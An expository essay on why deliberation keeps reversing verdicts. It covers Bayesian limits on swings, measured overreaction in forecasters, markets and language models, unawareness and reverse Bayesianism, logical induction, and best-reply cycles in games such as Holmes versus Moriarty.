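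The forecasters' credences moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. A Bayesian's expected movement on a question that starts at 50% is 0.25, so the excess would be 0.05, less than a third of the movement in one swing between 0.3 and 0.7. The typical forecaster was therefore far less changeable than Bostrom's voter, though a series of two reports can hardly show repeated swings.

Forecasters also differed widely around the average. About 64% of them moved too much, and those who did so in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. Among forecasters who gave more reports than average, the correlation between the two halves was 0.71. Some people seem much more prone to changing their minds than others, whatever the question.

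The baseball estimates came from Fangraphs, a statistics site whose algorithm estimates each team's chance of winning after every play. In one 2008 game, a San Diego player's tying home run raised his team's chance from 26.8% to 59.6%. Over 11,753 games, the estimates moved about 7% less than uncertainty fell, so even this carefully built algorithm failed the test by a small margin.

One possible reason is that the algorithm looks up how often teams in the same situation have won and ignores how the game got there. Its estimates can still be well calibrated, meaning that teams given a 60% chance win 60% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who responds only to the latest piece of evidence and forgets the rest can also be perfectly calibrated, yet she will never settle on a belief. Similarly, a voter who considered only the latest argument could be well calibrated and keep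 changing her mind forever.

The betting data covered 286,257 sports contracts traded on the British exchange Betfair during the games. Prices moved 4.6% more than uncertainty fell, or only 1.2% more once Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Markets may cancel out some of individual bettors' excess movement, but football bettors and forecasters of world events are different people answering different questions, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

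### Which mistakes cause excess movement

Augenblick and Rabin connect their test to four well-known mistakes with a simple formula:

new odds = (old odds)^α × (strength of the evidence)^β

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A person gives weight α to what she already knew and weight β to the new evidence. A Bayesian gives both a weight of 1, so a lower weight is too little and a higher one is too much. An α below 1 is base-rate neglect, and an α above 1 is confirmation bias. A β below 1 is underreaction, and a β above 1 is overreaction.

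They simulated people who see twenty pieces of evidence, each 75% reliable, and then learn the truth.

| Mistake | Exponent | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty | Certainty before learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate neglect | α = 0.85 | 1.66 | Too low |
| Overreaction | β = 1.15 | 1.16 | Too high |
| Underreaction | β = 0.85 | 0.84 | Too low |
| Confirmation bias | α = 1.15 | 0.87 | Too high, if the bias is strong |

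Base-rate neglect does the most damage because its effect compounds. With an α of 0.95, each new consideration reduces the weight of all earlier ones by only 5%, but after fourteen more considerations the first has less than half the weight it should. Even this mild neglect produces 14% too much movement. The forecasters' 20% excess could therefore come from slightly stronger neglect or from a β of about 1.2. Researchers could use the last column to distinguish the two, but only if they knew how certain a Bayesian would have been.

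Both mistakes pull credences towards 50% on average. Suppose someone with a credence of 20% is about to see evidence that is 80% reliable. A Bayesian will rise to 50% if it supports the claim and fall to about 6% if it doesn't, for an expected credence of 20%. An overreactor with a β of 2 will go to 80% or 1.5%, for an expected credence of 27%. With an α of ½ instead, the expected credence is 29%. Because the excess-movement test measures this pull towards 50%, it can't detect a mistake in a change that starts from exactly 50%.

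### Weak evidence and long chains of argument

Whether people overreact to evidence depends on how strong it is. Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 people a simple problem in which two possibilities started out equally likely and a signal of known reliability, varied across sixteen levels, favoured one of them. People inferred too little from signals that were right at least two thirds of the time and too much from signals that were right less than 60% of the time, with the estimated switch at 64%. They treated the weakest signals as about twice as strong as they were.

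Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, probably because researchers hadn't tested weak enough signals. Augenblick and colleagues propose that people perceive the strength of evidence imprecisely and adjust their estimates towards a moderate strength. Consistent with this, participants whose perceptions varied more made larger errors in both directions, and those with more experience of the task made smaller ones.

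According to their fitted formula, the typical participant treats a signal that is right 52% of the time as if it were right 53.2% of the time. The difference matters in the voting example, where the voter should go to the polls only if her credence that she has picked the better candidate is above 53%. Suppose she starts at 50% and hears arguments of this strength, alternately for and against her judgement. If she updated as a Bayesian, her credence would alternate between 50% and 52%, and she would stay at home throughout. If she updated like the typical participant, it would alternate between 50% and 53.2%, and her verdict would flip with each argument.

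The error is larger when people combine strong and weak evidence. If one reason is 90% reliable and each objection is an independent signal with 55% reliability, it takes eleven objections to outweigh the reason. Under the fitted formula, people would underweight the reason and overweight the objections, so they would change their minds after only seven. Speculative arguments about the far future are usually weak evidence, so a long chain of them would produce too many reversals.

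This is an extrapolation, because the participants judged signals, not arguments, and nobody can say how reliable an argument about economic growth is. When Augenblick and colleagues left a signal's strength uncertain, people still seemed to misjudge each of its possible strengths. But they also found that people who receive several signals together give too little weight to the number of signals. Someone who reads all eleven objections at once might therefore underreact to them, so the danger of overreaction is greatest when people read the objections one at a time.

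People also seem to look for the wrong evidence. When participants could buy up to three signals, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. A person who deliberates in the same way will collect minor objections instead of checking the premise her conclusion mostly depends on.

The same pattern appears where the stakes are higher. Augenblick and colleagues studied over 5 million bets on more than 20,000 sports events, and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500, a US share index. They couldn't observe how strong each piece of news was, so they used the time left until the outcome as a proxy. Today's news is usually a much better guide to share prices tomorrow than to prices in three months. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was near. For the options, the switch came about two weeks before they expired.

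People might therefore be especially prone to overreact on questions that won't be answered for decades, although the evidence covers months at most. Option prices reflect investors' attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs, which is one reason the controlled experiment matters.

### Details that carry no evidence

People can even change their minds in response to evidence that favours neither side. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked participants which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Each of ten rounds had a 45% chance of producing a clue that pointed to the guilty suspect, a 30% chance of one that pointed to the innocent suspect, and a 25% chance of one that favoured neither. The experimenters explained these chances, so participants could work out that a neutral clue should leave their credences unchanged.

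Many people revised their estimates back towards 50% after reading the clues, even though the clues were neutral. The effect was weaker when the same problem was about coloured balls drawn from urns, and it disappeared when a message saying that there was no new information replaced the neutral clues in the story. The neutral clues seem to have made people give less weight to the evidence they already had.

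This could add reversals to a ladder. After three clues against one suspect, a Bayesian who started at 50% is 77% sure that suspect is guilty. A single clue against the other suspect should lower that to 69%. But if a neutral detail has first reset her to 50%, the same clue takes her to 40% and reverses her verdict. A complete reset is the extreme case, but it described some participants best. Arguments about strategy often include stories, and an interesting but irrelevant remark about voters or computer chips might have the same effect on someone's view of an election or of hardware progress.

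Albertazzi and colleagues also simulated people who wait until they are sure enough to act. Those who responded to neutral details as the participants did needed more evidence to reach a decision. This mistake therefore delays decisions as well as causing unnecessary reversals.

### Entrenchment in language models

A verdict that never flips can also be a sign of bad reasoning. Entrenchment is a tendency to revise a credence further in the direction it already leans, whatever the evidence. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tests for entrenchment in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. The models reasoned about future events, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A second model then read the reasoning and estimated the first model's credence at the beginning and the end.

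The score used by He and colleagues is the slope of a line that predicts the change in a credence from its starting value. If credences that start at 70% rise by 4 points on average and those that start at 30% fall by 4, the slope is 0.2. A Bayesian's slope is zero. They found positive slopes across models, subjects and instructions. Where they could check the answers, a larger slope, meaning more entrenchment, went with lower accuracy. A model that opened cautiously and stated its full opinion only at the end would also have a positive slope, so style may explain some of this result.

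Entrenchment usually moves credences away from 50% and excess movement moves them towards it, but the two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose a person's 60% credences fall by 10 points on average and her 90% credences fall by 5. The slope is positive, which suggests entrenchment, yet both sets of credences move towards 50%, which is excess movement. The measures conflict because the slope compares her credences with one another, while excess movement compares them with 50%, so a group would do well to calculate both.

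In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a small language model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view but no new evidence. Its average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then stabilised. Kim and colleagues note that a stable average doesn't show that the model had become consistent, because individual runs could still be moving predictably. Stability also doesn't make an answer correct, since the model had gained only a record of its own opinions. People who keep rereading their old conclusions might settle in the same way.

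In a third study, *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five language models choose chemistry and biology experiments in batches, see the results, and choose again. The researchers applied both tests to the models' credences about which ingredients were best and found overreaction at every step, with no sign of entrenchment. The first results shifted these credences about three times as much as later ones.

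The two findings are compatible, because the models in the first study were mostly elaborating on existing opinions, while those in the second were receiving measurements. The same reasoner might therefore cling to a verdict when thinking alone and overreact to a new fact from someone else.

### How noise imitates overreaction

A stated credence only roughly measures what someone thinks. If each report has an independent random error with a standard deviation of σ, the errors add an average of 2σ² to her measured movement at every step. Suppose her true credence stays at 50%, but her reports vary with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Each new report then adds 0.005 on average. After fifty, she has learned nothing, but her measured movement has reached 0.25, the total expected of a Bayesian who goes from 50% to knowing the truth.

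Augenblick and Rabin considered whether such errors could explain the 20% figure for their forecasters. The errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points around a credence of 50%, which they find implausibly large. They also point out that random fluctuations in a person's actual opinion are a failure of rationality and shouldn't be corrected for.

Noise pushes the slope in the negative direction, which also suggests overreaction. When Akke and colleagues added random errors to the credences of a simulated ideal Bayesian, it failed both tests. Because noise of this kind lowers the slope, it can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, and it may have hidden some of the entrenchment.

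Akke and colleagues correct for noise in movement by using the way an error affects two successive changes in opposite directions. A report that is five points too high makes one change five points too large and the next five points too small. A Bayesian's true changes are uncorrelated, so if successive changes tend to cancel, the researchers can attribute this to noise, estimate the noise and subtract it. For the slope, they use the previous report in place of the current one, because its error is independent of the errors in the change they are predicting. After these corrections, the simulated Bayesian passed both tests.

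The movement correction would fail on a deliberation ladder, because real reversals cancel each other just as noise does. If someone's real credence swings between 0.3 and 0.7, her movement is 0.16 per step, but the formula would estimate the noise at 0.32 and remove all the movement. A group could avoid this by asking each member for her credence twice, with no new argument in between and enough time for her to forget her first answer. The average squared difference between the two answers estimates the noise to subtract from each step.

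### Finding out why a verdict keeps flipping

Frequent flips can come from overreaction, noise, a one-sided search for arguments, or strong evidence that points in different directions. Credences and some simple experiments can distinguish these causes, but verdicts alone can't because they don't show how far the credences moved.

| Cause | What the record would show | How to check |
|---|---|---|
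| Overreaction | Credences drift towards 50% on many questions | Measure excess movement after correcting for noise |
| Noise | Credences change when nothing new has arrived | Ask the same question twice |
| One-sided search | Each new argument opposes the current verdict | Have others search without knowing the verdict |
| Strong evidence | Large changes, matched on average by falls in uncertainty | Ask outsiders to rate the evidence without knowing the verdict |

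One-sided search is easy to confuse with overreaction. Someone who always looks for a reply to the latest argument, and doesn't allow for this in her credence, will tend to fail the test even if she judges each argument correctly on its merits. She needs to change how she finds arguments, since reacting less strongly to each one wouldn't help much.

A group that wanted to test its own ladders would have to fix the action and the claim in advance, then record each member's credence before and after every consideration, including those that changed nothing. It would also need many questions, because Augenblick and Rabin suggest using their main test only when the total movement of the credences in a data set is at least 3. Reaching that total takes about twelve questions that start at 50% and reach an answer.

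That is enough to make the test valid but not sensitive. In their simulations, people with a β of 1.2, who move about 20% too much, failed the test only 10% of the time with ten series of credences, 23% with thirty and 62% with a hundred. A Bayesian fails about 5% of the time. Ten colleagues who discuss the same argument don't provide ten independent series, so a small group might need years to detect a tendency as strong as the forecasters'.

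The group wouldn't have to wait for the answers, because movement and the fall in uncertainty should match on average between any two dates. This matters for questions about AI or the far future, which may not resolve in time to be useful. But members who all started with the same wrong opinion could still pass the test if they revised it consistently. In the simulations, the test rarely caught people whose only mistake was to start at 60% when they should have started at 50%.

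Nobody appears to have run such a test on strategic questions like the pace of hardware or economic growth. The closest evidence comes from the geopolitical forecasts, which were about questions settled within a few years. A failed test on a strategic question would also be harder to interpret, because a justified response to a consideration nobody had imagined would count as excess movement.

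## Convergence when new considerations were never imagined

The limits on how often a Bayesian can change her mind assume that she has thought of every possibility and worked out everything that follows from what she knows. Most rungs on a deliberation ladder break one of these conditions. The voter may never have thought of her friends' reaction. She may also not have worked out the fourth rung, that about half the voters in a close election are choosing the wrong candidate, although she could have done so just by thinking about what a close election is.

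Unawareness means never having conceived of a possibility. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance that insects can suffer is aware of the possibility but doubts it. They would be unaware only if the question had never occurred to them, in which case they would have no credence to revise.

Failing to see what one's beliefs imply is a different problem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, give the example of a computer program that works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. Someone who knows the program could work out its output just by thinking, but she couldn't work out how a hidden coin landed that way. Probability theory doesn't allow for her doubt about the digit. A Bayesian must be at least as sure of a conclusion as of the premises that imply it, so she must be as certain of the digit as of basic arithmetic.

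A person can give odds on a digit she has not yet calculated, but not on something she has never thought of. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) attribute unawareness to the limits of a person's language, not of her reasoning. Columbus could have listed reaching India, turning back and sinking as possible outcomes of his voyage, but not discovering a new continent.

### When the list of possibilities grows

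A Bayesian's list of possibilities only gets shorter. When evidence rules some out, she scales up the probabilities of the rest in equal proportion so that they add up to 1 again. Under Karni and Vierø's rule, she does the reverse when a new possibility appears. She scales down the probabilities of the old ones in equal proportion to make room for it, so the ratios between them stay the same.

The rule follows from the assumption that discovering a new possibility shouldn't change which of two bets she prefers if both pay the same in that possibility. If she thinks A is 60% likely and B 40%, she should be indifferent between winning $2 if A happens and $3 if B happens. To stay indifferent after she has thought of C, she must still think A is one and a half times as likely as B.

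For example, a funder on the first rung of the nanotechnology ladder might have thought of useful products, worth 10 units, and of an expensive failure, worth −5 (the figures are invented). Then somebody mentions new weapons, worth −40.

| Possibility | Before | Weapons given 5% | Weapons given 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful products (+10) | 60% | 57% | 54% |
| Expensive failure (−5) | 40% | 38% | 36% |
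| New weapons (−40) | Not conceived of | 5% | 10% |
| Expected value of funding | +4 | +1.8 | −0.4 |

The rule keeps the ratio of the first two rows at 3 to 2, but it doesn't determine how likely weapons are. Karni and Vierø accept this, and reply that Bayesian theory doesn't supply a person's starting probabilities either. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help the funder much. Her verdict reverses if she gives weapons a probability above about 9%, and she has to find her probability for weapons some other way.

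Thinking of a new option has a different effect from thinking of a new outcome. Suppose the funder realises that she could pay for safeguards instead. Each possibility she had listed splits into several, one for each way the safeguards could turn out, and under Karni and Vierø's rule the probabilities of these add up to the probability of the original possibility. She therefore compares funding with not funding just as she did before, though she may now prefer the safeguards to both.

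A person can also know of an action and an outcome without believing that the action could lead to the outcome. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. A Bayesian who gives such a link a probability of zero can never raise it, whatever she observes. In Karni and Vierø's model she can raise it, and she again scales down the other possibilities in equal proportion. For the doctors, discovering the link would have been a clear sign flip, because their precaution was spreading the disease.

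### When the old ratios should change

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson are among the philosophers who criticize reverse Bayesianism, which fails in some fairly ordinary cases. For example, thinking of weapons might lead the funder to expect governments to keep the research secret, which would make useful products less likely relative to failure. If the ratio of the two probabilities falls from 3:2 to 1:1, a 6% chance of weapons is enough to reverse her verdict.

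Under the original rule, her new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the value of the new possibility. The old part keeps its sign, so only the new possibility can reverse the verdict. The rule can therefore describe a rung that outweighs the earlier reasons or reveals a new scale, but not an undercutting rung, which changes the relative likelihood of the old possibilities. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extend the theory to some undercutting rungs by allowing a discovery to rule out possibilities that the person had taken seriously.

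Being told of a possibility can also be evidence. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, model a buyer who hasn't thought of all the costs a contractor might face. If she has overlooked only high costs, every contractor with such costs wants to tell her, because otherwise she won't offer a contract he can accept. If she has overlooked only low costs, no contractor tells her. When a contractor tells her of new costs, she considers why he did so, and keeps the old ratios between her probabilities only for the costs that his disclosure hasn't ruled out.

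Someone who hears about considerations from people with a stake in her decision is in a similar position. A nanotechnology company will gladly tell the funder about uses she hasn't imagined, but it has less reason to bring up weapons. The considerations she is missing may therefore mostly count against the company, and she shouldn't assume they cancel out.

### A catch-all for everything else

A reasoner who knows that she has probably missed something can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something I have not thought of", to her list. She can estimate its probability from how often such surprises have happened before, but its value is much harder to estimate. If the funder gives the catch-all a probability of 5%, her original estimate becomes 3.8 plus 5% of the catch-all's value. The verdict is then negative if that value is below −76, and she has no obvious way to tell whether it is.

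Karni and Vierø (2016) show how to represent a person who expects discoveries she can't yet describe, and how to infer from her choices the value she puts on them. Someone who pays extra to avoid an unfamiliar technology reveals that she dreads its unknown consequences, but her dread doesn't show that the consequences would be bad.

Steele and Stefánsson favour looking at how the unforeseen consequences of similar decisions turned out. That could work for a new drug, because medicine has a long record of side effects that nobody predicted. It helps much less with decisions about the next billion years, which have no close precedents. For those decisions, the value assigned to unforeseen consequences may remain so vague that the expected value has no clear sign.

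The trouble with values can also keep a verdict flipping after the probabilities have nearly stopped changing. Suppose the funder, starting again from +4, keeps discovering possibilities. The first gets a probability of 10% and a value of −80. Each later one gets half the probability of the one before, but has twice the stakes and favours the opposite side. Her estimates run

+4, −4.4, +3.8, −4.3, +3.8, …

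and the verdict reverses at every discovery for ever. Yet her two original possibilities always keep more than 80% of the probability between them. Reverse Bayesianism puts no limit on the stakes, so it can't guarantee that her verdict will settle.

### Credences as market prices

There is a convergence theorem for consequences that a reasoner hasn't worked out yet. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in mathematical claims. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, and a price of 70 cents represents a credence of 0.7. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes proofs, much as a community of mathematicians would.

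Traders look for mistakes in the prices. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share every day. She would risk only a limited sum before the proof appeared, and would gain 50 cents every day after that. Garrabrant and colleagues call a series of prices a logical inductor if no trader with a feasible strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. A strategy is feasible if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

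They also show how to calculate such prices. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, giving each a budget that limits her losses. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 50 cents on the first day and half as much on each day after that, so the combined trader's total gains never reach $1. The search succeeds because traders have to adjust their orders smoothly as prices change, so between a price at which a trader would buy and one at which she would sell, there is one at which she does neither.

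The prices can become reasonable long before proofs are found. If the late digits of π are hard to predict, the price of the claim that a particular late digit is a 7 approaches 10 cents, because about one digit in ten is a 7.

### Why the prices settle

The proof uses the same bet that limits a Bayesian's swings. If the price of a claim never settled, there would be two levels, say 40 and 60 cents, such that the price fell below 40 and rose above 60 infinitely often. A trader could buy one share each time the price fell below 40 cents and sell it when the price next rose above 60. She would gain at least 20 cents each time and never risk more than 40, so her profits would have no limit. This is impossible in a logical inductor, so the price must settle.

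The limit of one share matters because Garrabrant and colleagues' definition allows only limited risk. A trader who bought ten shares on the first fall, a hundred on the second and a thousand on the third might also profit every time, but the amount she risked would keep growing.

This conclusion is weaker than the one for a Bayesian, whose average number of swings has an upper limit. We get no such limit for a logical inductor. After a thousand rises from 40 to 60 cents, the trader has made at least $200, which the definition allows because it rules out only unlimited profits.

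Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate in general how long the prices take to settle, even if we ask only about claims that have a proof. Suppose a program could take any claim and any threshold below $1, and give a day after which the claim's price stays above that threshold if the claim is provable. We could then find out whether any given claim is provable. If it is, a search through all possible proofs will find one. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere below $1, say at 93 cents. We would eventually see the price below 95 cents after the day the program gave for that threshold, and we would know that no proof exists. But logicians have shown that no program can determine provability for every claim, so the program that gives the days can't exist either.

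This rules out a general formula for all claims, but not a bound for a particular claim. A claim that somebody has proved needs no bound.

Logical induction also doesn't deal with unawareness. Each day's prices cover a finite list of claims, and the list can grow, but the formal language fixes in advance every claim that could ever appear on it. This leaves out cases like Columbus's, where nobody in Europe had the words for what he was about to find.

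### The right answer without a signal

An ordinary decision procedure gives an answer and stops. Two papers in the March 1965 issue of a logic journal studied procedures that can revise their answers. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens if a procedure may revise its answer any finite number of times and nobody has to be able to tell when it has finished. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, called a problem "solved in the limit" if a procedure produces an endless series of guesses that are all correct and the same from some point on.

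No procedure that has to give a single final answer can determine, for every computer program, whether the program will ever stop running. Trial and error can, if we're allowed to revise our answer. We run the program and guess "no" while it keeps running, then switch to "yes" if it stops. We change our minds at most once and always end up with the right answer. But if the program is still running after a billion steps, we can't tell whether our "no" is final.

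Putnam also considers procedures that never need more than some fixed number of changes. With such a limit, we can be sure we have finished only after we have used up all the changes. If the voter somehow knew that her ladder had at most nine reversals, she could stop at the tenth rung. At the sixth, after five reversals, she would know only that no more than four were left.

Even trial and error can't tell us, for every ladder, whether the reversals will end. Suppose an observer watches a verdict and keeps guessing either "the reversals are over" or "there will be more". We can construct a ladder that defeats her by reversing the verdict whenever she guesses that the reversals are over, and only then. If she makes that guess infinitely often, the reversals never end, and she never settles on the right answer. If she eventually stops making it, the verdict is never reversed again, and she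 is wrong from then on. So no rule for guessing from past verdicts can work for every ladder, although real ladders aren't constructed to defeat an observer.

### From ideal reasoners to people

A ladder can converge in three senses: the verdict stops flipping, the estimate settles, or the reasoner can tell that it has settled. Logical induction makes credences settle, and trial and error makes the verdict stop flipping on the questions it can solve. Neither method lets a reasoner tell that the verdict or estimate has settled, even with unlimited time.

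Convergence theorems guarantee very little about the first ten rungs. If we replaced a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with random numbers, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can't make unlimited profits from a finite number of bad days. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical" and point out that it has no method for choosing what to think about next, which is most of what a person on a ladder does.

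A settled credence may also be useless for making a decision. When a claim can be neither proved nor disproved, its price in a logical inductor settles strictly between $0 and $1. Claims about whether faster hardware would be good are probably even less likely to have a proof than mathematical claims are. If a reasoner's credence in such a claim settles exactly at the point where her options look equally good, her verdict can keep flipping with every tiny change in that credence.

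The trading argument is more useful because it doesn't depend on anyone ever learning the answer. The trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 profits from the change in price, whether or not the claim is true and whatever moved the price. The voter could have traded shares in "voting is better, all things considered" before she had ever thought about her friends. If new ideas kept moving her credence between 0.3 and 0.7, a patient trader would gain 40 cents a share from every rise, however surprising each idea was.

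The voter can't be blamed for failing to anticipate the first few surprises. After the twentieth, she should expect more of them and keep her credence somewhere in the middle, even though she still can't guess what the next idea will be. This would steady her credence but not necessarily her verdict, since estimates like the funder's can keep changing sign as long as the stakes keep growing.

The negative results apply to people more directly. If an ideal reasoner has no general way to recognise her last change of mind, a person shouldn't treat a long time without a reversal, or a feeling of having thought of everything, as proof that she has reached hers. She may still be able to guarantee that her verdict on a particular question won't change, for example by showing that nothing she could have missed is large enough to matter. That is often easy when she is deciding what to have for dinner,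 but for the pace of hardware or economic growth, she would have to put a limit on the stakes of possibilities that nobody has described.

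## Reasoning about how rivals will respond

It is hard to prepare for a rung that nobody has imagined, but in a contest with another person, the next rung, "but they will expect that," is often obvious. Foreseeing it doesn't end the ladder, because the rung after it is just as obvious.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern took his example from the Sherlock Holmes story "The Final Problem". Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* describes the chase. Holmes leaves London on a train to Dover, where he can cross to the Continent. His enemy, Professor Moriarty, sees him go and hires a faster train. Holmes's train stops once on the way, at Canterbury, and Moriarty will kill Holmes if they both get off at the same station.

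Holmes should go to Dover, because he can escape from there. But Moriarty will expect that, so Holmes should get off at Canterbury. Moriarty will expect that too, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. According to Sakai, Morgenstern discussed this problem in papers of 1928 and 1935 but could not solve it.

### Choosing at random

The mathematician John von Neumann's solution is for Holmes to choose at random with set probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. In their 1944 book on game theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern gave Moriarty 100 points if he kills Holmes, −50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and 0 if Holmes gets off safely at Canterbury but remains in England. The game is zero-sum, meaning whatever one player gains, the other loses.

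Suppose Holmes gets off at Canterbury with 60% probability. Moriarty can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 points if he stops at Canterbury, and 0.4 × 100 = 40 if he goes on to Dover. He can't do better than 40 even if he knows Holmes's exact odds, so the thought that Moriarty will expect them no longer gives Holmes a reason to change them. Holmes would do worse with a fair coin, because Moriarty could then expect 50 points by going to Dover.

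By a similar calculation, Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60%. The two men then meet 48% of the time. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's remark that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London. In the story, he gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go past. Von Neumann and Morgenstern excuse him for treating a 60% probability as a certainty.

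The right odds depend on what each outcome is worth. In Brown University's *Handout 4 for Zero Sum Games*, Holmes cares only about reaching Europe, and the boat from Canterbury gets him there half the time. He should then get off at Canterbury two times in three, which gives him only a one in three chance of reaching Europe.

The odds settle, but there is still no verdict on which station is better, because at these odds both have the same expected value for Holmes. The random choice protects him only if Moriarty can't find out its outcome.

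### Replies that settle, oscillate or explode

Holmes's ladder never ends unless he randomises, but some others in which each side replies to the other do end. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 economic model, the ladder may or may not end. Several firms sell the same product, and each chooses how much to produce. Suppose the price is 130 minus the total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. A firm's best reply, meaning its most profitable output given what the others produce, is then half of (120 − the others' total output). The firms are in equilibrium when each is making its best reply to the rest.

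Suppose every firm starts 4 units above its equilibrium output and in each round chooses its best reply to what the others produced in the previous round.

| Number of firms | Equilibrium output of each | Start | First round | Second round | Deviation multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 44 | 38 | 41 | −½ |
| 3 | 30 | 34 | 26 | 34 | −1 |
| 4 | 24 | 28 | 18 | 33 | −1½ |

With two firms, the deviations alternate in sign and die out (+4, −2, +1). With three, they alternate for ever without shrinking (+4, −4, +4), and with four they grow (+4, −6, +9). In general, each round multiplies a shared deviation by −(*n* − 1)/2, where *n* is the number of firms. Each firm changes its output by half as much as the others' total has changed, in the opposite direction. With four firms, that total combines three equal changes, so each firm's response is 1.5 times as large as the change each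 rival made.

Economists usually credit this result to a 1960 article by Theocharis, but Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz point out in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* that Tord Palander had published it in Swedish in 1939. They also show that if outputs can't fall below zero, the four firms end up alternating between producing nothing and producing 60 units each, the amount that would be best for a firm with no competitors. Each firm chooses the best output given what its rivals produced in the last round, but the rivals change their output at the same time, so its expectation is wrong every round.

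People don't seem to behave like this. In *Stability of the Cournot Process*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) put 48 people into four-firm markets for 40 rounds and gave them a button that calculated their best reply. In half the markets, participants could change their output every round, so best replies should have produced wild swings. In the other half, each person had a one-in-three chance each round of having to repeat their last output, which should have made the market stable. The two kinds of market hardly differed. Average total output was about 83 in one and 84 in the other, close to the equilibrium of 79.

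The participants moved exactly to their best reply only about 5% of the time. More often they moved part of the way, and they also tended to imitate the average of the others. Moving part of the way is enough to stabilise the market. If each of our four firms moves only halfway to its best reply, its output goes from 28 to 23 to 24.25 and soon settles at 24. The same should work for someone reasoning about rivals, as long as she treats each "but they will respond" as a reason to adjust her estimate rather than replace it.

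But caution isn't always enough. Huck and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier two-firm experiment by Cox and Walker, in which players almost never came near an equilibrium that was unstable in theory.

### How many steps to think ahead

In another game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, the average will be about 50, so the best guess is 33. If everyone else works that out and picks 33, the best guess is 22. If they work that out too, it is 15, and so on towards 0. Economists call this level-*k* reasoning, where *k* is the number of steps a person takes.

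These steps all go in the same direction, so there are no reversals, and zero is the only number that everyone can guess without anyone wishing they had guessed differently. But someone who reasons all the way to zero usually loses. In Rosemarie Nagel's laboratory experiments, published in the 1990s, most people took only one or two steps in the first round, and the average guess was in the thirties. If the average is 36, the winning number is 24. Someone who took two steps and guessed 22 is very close, while someone who guessed 0 is further away than a person who took only one step.

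The best plan is to think one step further than one's rivals, which requires knowing how far they think. In the story, Holmes believes he knows this about Moriarty. "There are limits, you see, to our friend's intelligence," he tells Watson after Moriarty's train has gone past. If Moriarty stops after a certain number of steps, Holmes survives by taking one more, but if he takes two more, he gets off at the same station as Moriarty. Evidence about how a rival thinks can end this kind of ladder, but more reasoning can't. The evidence has to be good, because an error of one step reverses the verdict.

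### Learning from a rival's past

Someone who faces the same rival repeatedly can use the rival's record instead. In a rule called fictitious play, each player assumes that the other will choose each move as often as in the past, and makes the best reply to that. Each of the four firms would then reply to the others' average output so far, not just their output in the last round. Over successive rounds, each firm's output would be 28, 18, 25.5 and 24.25, and would converge on 24. Huck and colleagues note that the rule converges in every game of this type, but it described their participants poorly. Nearly half of the participants' changes in output went in the opposite direction from the rule's prediction.

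Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play also works in any zero-sum game with two players and a finite number of moves. If Holmes and Moriarty could repeat their chase indefinitely, the share of trips on which Holmes got off at Canterbury would approach 60%, even though he would never stop switching between stations. Fictitious play isn't guaranteed to work outside zero-sum games. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley described a game with three moves for each player in which the players cycle through the same pairs of moves. They stay with each pair for longer and longer, so the averages never settle.

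Such cycles can be common. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, studied two-player games with random payoffs, in which the players take turns making their best reply to the other's last move. When each player has 30 moves to choose from and the players' payoffs are unrelated, 84% of games contain at least one cycle, and 36% have no pair of moves at which both players would stop. Cycles are more likely when what helps one player usually hurts the other. With payoffs correlated at −0.7, 97.3% of games contain at least one cycle, even when each player has only 10 moves to choose from.

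Cycles are much rarer with only two actions to choose from, as in many questions on a deliberation ladder. For two players with two actions each, the chance of a cycle is one in eight if their payoffs are unrelated and one in three if the game is zero-sum.

About half of the 30-move games contain both a cycle and a stopping point, so the outcome depends on where the players begin. In one four-move example by Pangallo and colleagues, play from the same starting position cycles forever if one player goes first, but reaches a stable outcome in a single step if the other does. Two people who reason correctly about the same contest may therefore disagree about whether the reversals end, because they assumed different players move first.

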